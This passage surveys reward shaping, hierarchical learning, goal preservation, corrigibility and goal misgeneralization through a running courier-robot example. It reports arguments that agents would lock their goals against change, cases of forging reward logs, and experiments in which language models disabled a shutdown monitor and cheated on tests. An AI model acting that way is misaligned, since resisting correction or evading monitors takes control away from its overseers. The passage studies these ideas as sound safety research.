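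The result also holds when actions have uncertain outcomes. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, goes through the proof. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

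Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets and take it away again:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is the original equation with $R + F$ as the reward and $Q - \Phi$ as the value. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same.

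For the courier, let $\Phi$ be 3 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the delivery. Picking up the key pays $0.9 \times 3 - 0 = 2.7$. Dropping it costs 3. Completing the delivery also costs 3, because the potential falls to 0 when the task ends. Delivering is therefore worth

$$2.7 + 0.9 \times (10 - 3) = 9$$

as it was without any bonus. Each round of the loop is worth $2.7 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0$, so looping for ever is worth nothing.

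The deduction at the end is easy to overlook. If the designer left the potential at 3 because the robot still had the key in its gripper, the last step would subtract only 0.3. Using the key would then be worth $2.7 + 0.9 \times 9.7 = 11.43$, and the robot would again choose it over the clerk's better route.

The theorem applies when the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and the action. The potential must also depend only on the state, so if the designer wants to reward progress through a list of subgoals, the state has to include which ones the agent has achieved. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the task must eventually end whatever the agent does, and the potential must be 0 at the end.

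Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by the same positive number, can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, the courier still delivers its parcel when it gets a plain bonus of 1 for each pickup, but the designer has to know the layout and the discount factor to be sure of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes in reward that leave the best policies the same in a given task.

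### Choosing the potential

The theorem doesn't show which potential will speed up learning. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the true value of each state. For the courier, this is 9 at the start and 10 once it has the key. Both correct steps then give a reward of 0, whereas waiting at the start gives −0.9 and dropping the key gives −1.9, so the courier only has to avoid immediate losses. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

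In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, with each step costing 1. Their simpler potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals that the agent has achieved and $t$ is an estimate of how many steps it would need to reach the goal directly. If $t$ is 20, the potential is −18 at the start and −2 after the fourth flag. Each flag is worth a bonus of 4, enough to tell the agent that it is making progress.

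Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a designer can get the same effect without bonuses by adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates. The learner then makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. The courier, for example, would start with estimates that are 3 higher for every action it can take while holding the key. Such a bonus therefore works like an initial belief that the key is worth having, which experience can correct, and does not give the robot a second end. Hume would have recognised the difference between this and a bonus for every pickup, since he thought a desire for a means should vanish once the belief behind it had gone.

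### Managers and subtasks

A designer can also reward one part of a system for achieving subgoals without rewarding the whole system for them. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) arranged learners in a hierarchy where managers set tasks for sub-managers, who might set tasks for others below them. In a simple maze, the hierarchy came to explore more efficiently than an ordinary Q-learner.

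The hierarchy depends on a principle called reward hiding. A manager has to reward a sub-manager for carrying out its command, whether or not the command helps the manager satisfy its own superior. Suppose a manager in the courier orders a sub-manager to fetch the key when the door is already open. The sub-manager is rewarded for fetching it, but the manager has wasted a step and has to learn to give better orders.

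The devaluation test would give different results at different levels of this robot. The sub-manager would fail, because fetching the key is its final end as long as the order stands. The whole robot would pass once the manager had learned not to give the order when the door is open. So even if part of an agent pursues the key for its own sake, the agent as a whole may not.

In later feudal systems, the manager learns its own commands instead of choosing them from a fixed list. It picks a direction in a learned representation of the agent's situation, and a worker earns reward for moving that way. Chadha's network works similarly. Some designs also give the worker part of the reward for the whole task, which relaxes reward hiding but makes the worker's reward depend partly on whether the command was useful.

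Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described another kind of hierarchy in 1999. An option is a policy together with the situations in which the agent may start it and a rule for when it ends. The courier robot might have one option for fetching the key from downstairs and another for finding a clerk. It needs no separate reward for finishing an option, because it judges each option only by where it leads and how long it takes. Suppose the robot needs eight steps to fetch the key and five to find the clerk, and a delivery on the next step earns a reward of 10. Fetching the key is worth $0.9^8 \times 10 \approx 4.3$ and finding the clerk $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$, so the robot looks for the clerk.

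A robot that learns subtasks separately can end up doing the whole task inefficiently. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives the example of a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a place in the next room. Suppose the nearer door is two steps away and leaves nine steps to go, while the farther door is four steps away and leaves four. A robot that learns "leave the room" as a separate task will take the nearer door and need 11 steps instead of 8.

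Dietterich calls the resulting policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies for the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best the hierarchy allows for the whole task, uses the farther door. Dietterich deliberately aimed for recursive optimality because a robot that can learn to leave a room without considering why it is leaving can use the same skill on every errand.

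According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), designers can get hierarchical optimality where they need it by giving a subtask relevant facts about the wider task. The designer could include the robot's destination in the subtask and add a penalty for the distance left at each door. The total penalty would then be $2 + 9 = 11$ for the nearer door and $4 + 4 = 8$ for the farther one, so the robot would correctly choose the farther door. But it would have to learn more for each new destination.

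*Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) points out that even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible, because it is optimal only within the constraints of the hierarchy. If nobody gave the robot a subtask for using the window, the robot won't use it, just as a task network rules out methods that its designer did not write.

### When a different reward helps

In the work described so far, rewarding a means was either a mistake or something to cancel out. Singh and colleagues asked which reward would make an agent do best on a separate measure, called fitness. They put an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Eating relieved hunger for only one step, and the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Drinking relieved thirst for a while but did not itself add to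 fitness.

The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one rewarded the agent for not being hungry. It also gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on hunger also penalized thirst.

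The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Other rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but it then did not eat often enough. So rewarding the means helped the agent only when the penalty was within a narrow range.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did could yet raise its fitness. The best of the more than 54,000 reward functions searched penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open. With this reward, the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for fitness did not start learning that opening boxes leads to food until the food appeared.

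This agent valued opening boxes before it had ever found food in one, because the researchers' search had built in that interest from the start. An observer might compare it to Mill's miser, since it opens boxes even when they are empty, but the miser came to love money by using it to buy things. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution likewise built in play and curiosity.

### Limited agents and their designers' goals

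Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explained why such rewards help. A designer's goal may be a poor one to give an agent that can't plan far ahead, see everything or model its surroundings accurately. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten, and the alternative also rewarded the bird for actions it had not recently taken in the same place.

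A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whichever reward it had. A bird that could look eight steps ahead could always plan a route to the worm, and the alternative reward gave it no advantage. Between these extremes the alternative reward helped considerably, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In other experiments, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but had other limits. In one, it could see a worm only when it was in the same square. In another, the shortest way to the worm led through a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. In a third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm if it took the direct route, and the bird couldn't represent how the wind depended on the worm's location. For the last two, the alternative reward included a penalty for going where the bird's predictions had been poor. The table gives the average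 number of worms eaten per 10,000 steps.

| Limit | Designer's reward | Best alternative reward | Agent without the limit, or best route round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 335 | 806 | 826 |

With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. With the alternative reward, it took the long way round. The rewards also worked outside the environment the researchers had tuned them for. With the best reward for the dark room, the bird earned 782 worms in the environment with the fan.

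These results are consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns the best policy, not what a limited agent will do. A potential can help a limited agent too. A courier that looks only one step ahead sees no reward in picking up the key and chooses at random. With a potential of 3 for holding the key, it sees a gain of 2.7 and picks it up. It then sees a gain of 7 for delivering and a loss of 3 for dropping the key, so it delivers. But to choose a helpful potential, the designer has to know roughly which situations are valuable. Sorg and colleagues' reward for trying neglected actions works even when the designer doesn't know where the next worm will be.

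Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having a goal different from its designer's. If so, the case for rewarding means weakens as agents improve, and their last experiment suggests the risk may grow. In that experiment, the designer wanted a jointed arm to swing its tip up past a line in as few steps as possible. An agent learned faster at nearly every setting when its reward for each step was about $h - 0.1$, where $h$ is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5.

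Just below the line, the agent receives a reward of close to 0.4 a step, and this reward stops when the tip crosses. An agent skilled enough to keep the tip there could collect more reward by never finishing, much as the bicycle agent did by circling. The reward would then have produced a proxy goal, which matched the designer's goal while the agent was learning but diverged from it later.

In these experiments the researchers chose a reward before the agent's life began and did not change it afterward. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that uses the agent's experience to adjust its reward during its life. The agent pursues its current reward while the method changes that reward in whatever direction should better serve the designer's goal. The agent's ends therefore change as it pursues them, but the designer's goal, which guides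 the changes, stays fixed.

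## Whether a rational agent preserves its final goal, since 2007

The agents of Sorg, Lewis and Singh could not interfere with the method that adjusted their rewards. A more capable agent might foresee such a change and try to prevent it. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that almost any rational agent would have reason to, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it.

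These writers usually call a final end a terminal value and a means an instrumental value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, explained the distinction with an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone who wants chocolate puts her car keys in her pocket so that she can drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, she takes the keys out again.

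Yudkowsky's model of an ideal decision-maker needs only a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death has a utility of 0. Her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug, so he gives it to her.

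Nothing in this calculation has instrumental value, because each action leads directly to an outcome. Instrumental value appears only when the agent saves effort by planning in steps. If holding the key nearly always leads to an open door, a courier robot can look for ways to get the key without working out each time what will follow. Yudkowsky thinks an agent should abandon this shortcut wherever the usual result doesn't follow. For example, a driver who needs to get into her car shouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would let her in.

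In Yudkowsky's model, the terminal value of an event does not depend on its consequences. He says he would not save his sister if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her survival would be worth as much as before, but the outcome would also include the loss of the Earth, which outweighs her survival.

Like Hume, Yudkowsky concludes that when an agent's utility function is fixed, the value of a means depends only on what the agent believes its effects will be. He is describing an ideal agent, and he admits that the human brain does not clearly separate the value of means from the value of ends.

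### The argument for protecting a goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals from change. Bostrom (2012) explains in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent such changes, because it is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them then.

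Suppose the courier has 200 hours of work left and needs two hours for each parcel, so it can deliver 100. There is a 20 percent chance that somebody will replace its goal tonight, after which it would deliver nothing. If it leaves its software unlocked, it will deliver 80 parcels on average. If it spends an hour locking the software, it will have time for 99.5, so it locks the software.

Bostrom points out that the argument applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent will often change its subgoals as it learns. The argument also doesn't require the robot to value its own survival. If an exact copy would take over its round, the parcels will arrive whatever happens to the original. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping the goal may matter more to software agents than keeping any particular body.

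The argument depends on several premises:

- The goal concerns what happens after the possible change. A robot that wants only to put down the parcel in its gripper has nothing to protect tonight.
- The agent's own later efforts make a difference. If another courier would deliver the parcels just as well, they will arrive anyway.
- The agent foresees how a new goal would change its conduct.
- The agent judges the future by its present goal and not by the one it would have then.
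- Protecting the goal is worth the cost. If the chance of replacement were 0.4 percent, locking the software would save 0.4 parcels on average and cost half a parcel's worth of time.
- Changing the goal would not itself serve the goal.

Bostrom gives several cases in which the last premise fails. An agent may need the trust of others, who may give it only if they can verify that the agent values keeping promises as an end in itself. Others may reward it for having goals they like. It may already want to become compassionate. To save memory, it may also delete a part of its utility function that will almost never affect a choice.

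People sometimes change their goals knowingly. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. She may already want to become a person who loves someone in this way, or she may want the life of a parent and accept the new goal as part of it. Her decision resembles that of Schmidtz's school-leaver, who chose nursing to have a vocation.

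### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents would protect their goals. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command, instead of a move, to replace its utility function with one that assigns the top score to every situation. Whether it should type the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

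Suppose the courier can rewrite itself in the same way. Its current utility function gives 1 point for each parcel delivered. The new one would give 1 point for each idle hour, so a robot with that function would sit still for all 200 hours.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. Suppose a hedonistic courier robot expects 100 points if it keeps its current function and 200 if it switches to one that rewards idle hours. It will switch. This comparison is odd because the two functions have no common scale. If the new function gave only 0.4 points per idle hour, switching would score 80 and the robot would keep delivering. But if the robot could choose any function, it would choose one that gives every outcome the highest possible score.

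An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present utility function but assumes that rewriting itself will not change its behavior. The courier expects to deliver 100 parcels whether or not it rewrites itself, so it is indifferent. It may rewrite itself by accident, and then it will deliver nothing.

A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it foresees that it would sit idle after the rewrite. It expects 100 points for keeping its function and 0 for rewriting it, so it keeps the function.

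| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Conduct it expects after a rewrite | Keep | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Idleness | 100 | 200 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Deliveries as before | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Idleness | 100 | 0 |

In symbols, the realistic agent values an action $a$ at

$$Q(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u + \gamma V_u^{\pi'}\right]$$

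where $u$ is the score that its present utility function gives to the next step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\pi'$ is the policy it will have after the action. $V_u^{\pi'}$ is what following that policy is worth by its present utility function. The ignorant agent wrongly uses its present policy in place of $\pi'$, and the hedonistic agent uses its later utility function in place of $u$.

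Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse after some possible next observation, it has a lower expected value than the current policy, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. The agent therefore doesn't adopt the new policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

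Bill Hibbard had proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. The later theorem holds no matter how the agent breaks ties.

A realistic agent, by definition, predicts how it will actually behave in the future and evaluates that behavior by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by that goal. They show which parts of Omohundro's argument are necessary, since an agent that does not predict its future behavior, or does not evaluate it by its present goal, may change that goal. The theorem does not show that intelligent agents in general are realistic.

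The theorem also covers only changes that the agent chooses. In this framework, an agent that learns by Q-learning follows a single policy throughout, even though its choices change with experience. Mill's miser never decided to love money, so a proof about deliberate rewriting is little help in judging whether practice could change a machine's goals in the same way.

The theorem also does not rule out tampering with the information that the utility function uses. If the courier robot's function counts entries in a delivery log, the robot may forge entries without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. If the designers meant the agent to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

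### Small errors that grow

A realistic agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that sometimes choose slightly worse ones. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$, then after $t$ steps of possible self-modification the worst loss is, up to a constant factor,

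$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that the whole future can be worth when each step is worth at most 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth at most 10. If the permitted error $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. The loss grows because the agent discounts distant losses. A rewrite that will ruin everything 44 steps from now reduces the value the agent calculates today by only $10 \times 0.9^{44} \approx 0.097$, which is within the permitted error. So an agent that almost always acts well by its present goal can still adopt a rewrite that destroys the goal later.

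Errors of knowledge do not grow this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is $2 \times 0.01 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.2$ at every step. The agent will not adopt a rewrite that looks worse by its nearly correct standard. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, which not every imperfect agent will reach. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it.

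### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Suppose that on Monday night a courier robot has the goal of delivering a parcel on Tuesday, but it then drops the goal and spends Tuesday in its dock. By Tuesday it no longer has the goal that would require it to take steps towards delivering the parcel. On their view, the robot never has the goal while failing to take a means the goal requires.

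Means-rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality is choosing ends for good reasons. A person who gives up a worthwhile end may be failing at ends-rationality. But Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion about agents with almost any goal, including goals that nobody has good reason to pursue, so they can rely only on means-rationality.

Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They argue only that an agent can give up the goal without being irrational, and they do not predict that agents will do so.

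An obvious reply is that the robot still has the goal on Monday night and knows that the parcel will not arrive unless it keeps the goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means, which the robot fails to take. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that the robot does not fail to achieve its goal while it still has it, because the delivery fails on Tuesday, after the goal is gone.

This answer makes too much depend on when the failure happens. Suppose somebody is certain to erase the robot's goal at midnight, but tonight the robot can set a trolley to carry the parcel upstairs at noon tomorrow. If it wants the parcel to arrive and doesn't set the trolley, it has neglected a means to a goal it has now, even though the delivery will fail after the goal is gone. People who write wills likewise plan for events that will happen when they no longer have any goals. Southan, Ward and Semler could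 say that keeping a goal is a special kind of means, but they would have to explain why the rule that requires the robot to set the trolley doesn't also require it to keep its goal.

The timing argument works better for an agent that simply changes its mind, since an agent can satisfy the norm of coherence between ends and means by giving up the end. On Monday night the robot can stop intending to deliver the parcel without breaking that norm, but it breaks the norm if it schedules a program to erase the intention at midnight while still intending to deliver the parcel.

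Decision theorists also reply that if the robot's utility function counts parcels delivered over the whole future, the robot ranks a future with 100 deliveries above one with none. This ranking includes futures in which the robot no longer cares about parcels, so when it rewrites itself, it chooses the future it ranks lower.

But not every goal has to take this form. Suppose the robot aims only to avoid ever wanting to deliver a parcel and failing. It can avoid this just as surely by dropping the goal as by delivering every parcel. Unlike the ignorant agent, this robot foresees that it will sit idle, but it doesn't count idleness as a failure once the goal is gone. Such an agent has no reason to protect its goal, and it seems to break no rule of instrumental rationality.

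The prediction that still holds is that an agent will protect its goal if it ranks whole futures by that goal, foresees what a change would do and can prevent the change without giving up much. Whether a particular machine meets these conditions depends on its design and training, so we can't infer it from the machine's intelligence alone.

### How many goals favour their own preservation

Bostrom claims that preserving its goals, like acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of his paper *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow tests this claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, supposes that the function is selected at random, and asks whether she would then be more likely to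 choose some acts than their alternatives.

Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires. A simple case shows why one might expect it. Suppose the courier will choose tomorrow between two errands, worth 10 and 0 by its present desires. If it keeps those desires, it will choose the errand worth 10. If somebody replaces them at random, it is equally likely to choose either errand, so its choice will be worth 5 on average by its present desires. The advantage of keeping its desires is the same whichever errand it prefers now.

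He also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources. His analysis therefore supports goal preservation more than it supports most other items on the list. But a bias here means only that Sia is more likely to make such a choice than some of the alternatives, not that she will probably make it. This is a much weaker claim than that almost any intelligent agent will protect its goal.

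There are also clear exceptions, in which changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button will give her the sole goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right one will give her back her original goal. If she presses ten times and follows whichever goal she has, she will press the left button five times. If she refuses to let her goal change, she can never press it.

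Gallow also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, the courier would benefit from a secure goal even when locking its software isn't worth the time. A prediction about behaviour has to account for these drawbacks, which depend on what else the agent wants.

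The assumption of random desires is also open to doubt. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument but points out that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it is to promote a goal, which they don't give. If promoting a goal means making success more probable, for example, we still have to say more probable than what. If the courier keeps its goal, the deliveries are more probable than if it sat idle, but not more probable than if a better courier replaced it.

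### Goals that accept updates

A designer can try to build an agent for which one of the argument's premises is false. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one, meaning one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes made through approved channels.

Suppose the courier robot's route passes a supervisor, and there is an even chance that she will order it by radio to stop delivering. Going straight to the office is worth 10 to the robot if it refuses such orders and 5 if it accepts them. It can also disable her radio first, which takes longer and is worth 8 either way.

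With its original goal, the robot goes straight to the office and refuses any order. If the designer forbids refusal, it disables the radio, because doing so scores 8 rather than 5. If the designer instead gives a large bonus for each order it obeys, it may seek out orders.

Hudson's method gives the robot a free way to refuse orders, so that disabling the radio is never worth the trouble. It then rewards each action as if the robot had refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it actually accepts:

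$$R = Q(\text{same action, refusing}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if it accepts} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses}\end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the action under the original goal. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot goes straight to the office and accepts any order.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept orders | 5 | 10.1 |
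| Disable the radio, refuse orders | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the radio, accept orders | 8 | 8.1 |

The robot gets the bonus for being willing to accept an order, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to seek orders. The method also sets the discount factor to 0, so the robot considers only the reward for its present action, not which goal it will have afterwards. It can still take the future into account, because $Q$ already includes the long-term results, valued by the original goal.

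Hudson proves that the transformed goal works without reducing performance before an update arrives, provided that the original goal places no value on its own content and that an action's results don't depend on which goal the agent has. Preventing updates by other means must also have at least a small downside for the agent, because otherwise the transformed goal would give the robot no reason not to jam the radio. A corrigible agent can still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or unintentionally disable the radio.

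Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. Models told to pass the tests disabled the monitor in 73 percent of cases when they knew they could, but models whose instructions described the transformed goal did so in only 1 percent. The latter still cheated about nine times in ten. The models got this goal from a prompt, so the test does not show that training would instil it.

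The method is consistent with Omohundro's argument because it removes the agent's interest in what happens after the present action. Hudson also shows that removing this interest is hard to avoid. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions and its goal never gives it a reason to avoid interruption partway through an action, its reward cannot depend on the action's results.

Another approach is to give the courier robot the final goal of carrying out its supervisor's wishes, so that an order to stop changes only a subgoal. The designer then has to make sure that the robot has learned this goal and not merely the goal of making the deliveries the supervisor used to ask for.

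### A difference in kind or in degree

All these arguments assume that we can tell an agent's final goals from its instrumental ones. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) that the two differ in kind. Someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But she does mind if it melts while she is out buying cocoa for the cake. Her goal of getting cocoa comes with an unstated condition that she should not ruin the rest of the plan.

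The same applies to the courier's key. A robot that wants the key to deliver a parcel will not drain its battery or crush the parcel to get it, but a robot that wants the key as its only final end might do both. We therefore can't represent the instrumental goal as a smaller version of the final one, with a fixed number of points for holding the key, because the key is worth nothing if the robot has no battery left to use it.

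Wentworth and Lorell hope this could help designers build corrigible agents, since an agent with only instrumental goals would try not to interfere with other parts of a wider plan. But it would have reason to protect only what the plan needs. The robot has a reason to spare its own battery but not the caretaker's lunch, if nobody's plan includes that lunch. It also has to know, or guess well, what the rest of the plan requires.

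The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the difference between a means and a final end is one of degree. On his account, an agent adopts some strategies early because they work, and these gradually become harder to give up as it builds later strategies on them. Suppose the courier robot first learns to open doors with keys, then plans its routes around the key room, puts its charger there and agrees on collection times with the caretaker. If the building switches to cards, the robot can't give up keys without reorganising almost everything else it does. It may then treat getting keys, which began as a means, much as it would treat a final end.

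A defender of a sharp distinction between means and ends can say that something may be hard to change without being valuable for its own sake. Suppose switching from keys to cards would take the robot as much time as 30 deliveries. If cards would allow only 20 extra deliveries over its working life, a robot that cares only about deliveries should stay with keys. If cards would allow 50 and the robot knows this but still stays with keys, the time needed to switch doesn't explain its choice. It is either acting from habit or has come to value keys for themselves.

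This test assumes that the robot has a standard separate from its hardened strategies, such as the number of deliveries. Yudkowsky's ideal agent has one in its utility function. The kind of agent Ngo describes may lack such a standard, because it may judge every proposed change by other strategies it adopted along the way. It would resist some changes more than others, but it might have no single final goal for the preservation argument to apply to.

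## Learned subgoals and goal drift in trained AI systems, since 2019

On Ngo's account, a courier may keep seeking keys because it has built other strategies on them. A system can also learn a means as its goal for a simpler reason. Training rewards behaviour, and a robot that seeks keys may behave in training just like one that seeks to make deliveries.

Suppose every training errand involves one locked office, one key and one parcel, and the robot earns reward only for the delivery. One network might learn to fetch the key because it opens the door. Another might learn to head for any key in sight and then carry its load through whichever door the key opens. Both earn full reward, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as which rule is easier for the network to learn. The shaping theorem doesn't help here, because the designer already rewards only the end.

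The second network has a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but would lead to different behavior if somebody hung ten keys in the corridor.

### Two routes to a proxy goal

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an early account of learned goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used the term "mesa-optimizers" for trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Such a system may behave well in training even though its objective differs from the one its designers trained it on.

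In side-effect alignment, a system meets the designer's objective as a direct result of pursuing its own. Suppose the courier robot's only objective is to empty its tray, and the only surfaces it can reach in the training building are the addressees' desks. It delivers every parcel in training, but in a building with a bin beside the lift, it would tip the parcels into the bin.

In instrumental alignment, the system does what the designer wants as a means to something else. Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver parcels, but the robot's goal is to hold as many keys as possible. If a caretaker hands over each new key only after the previous parcel has arrived, the robot will deliver parcels to get keys. It will stop delivering them when someone leaves the key cupboard open, because it can then take the keys directly.

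### Keys and chests

In 2019, learned subgoals and goal drift in trained AI systems were only possibilities. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that kept their skills in new surroundings but used them to pursue the wrong goal. One of their experiments dealt directly with a means to a goal.

The agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It picked up any key it touched, and it opened any chest it touched while it had a key. Opening a chest used up a key. The agent earned reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

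In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it left the remaining chests shut and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

Training didn't prevent this because, with three keys and six chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that collects all the keys loses almost nothing. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, but the penalty for collecting them is still small. The agent's discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's value by only about 5 percent, since $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended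 goal does, or if the network encounters it more often. In the training mazes, the agent had to find a key before each chest it opened.

The maze differed each time and the agent still found its way to the keys, so it was not repeating a fixed series of movements. By James's standard, a fixed end with varying means, it was pursuing keys. But its network had no memory and chose each move from the current image alone. A learned response such as "approach the nearest key" would produce most of what the researchers saw, and an animal psychologist might call that a habit. The episodes with the displayed keys fit this reading, because an agent that wanted to have keys would have had no reason to pursue ones it already had. Its behaviour there resembles that of the rats that gnawed a lever signalling food. Alternatively, it may have mistaken the display for keys lying in the maze, in which case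 it was pursuing its usual goal on a false belief.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to separate goal-directed systems ("agents") from systems that merely respond ("devices"). For a path $\tau$, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The test compares two weighted averages of the probability of the system's path. The first averages over reward functions $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and the second over possible devices $d$. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. If the first average is larger and the system still earns little reward, it has learned the wrong goal.

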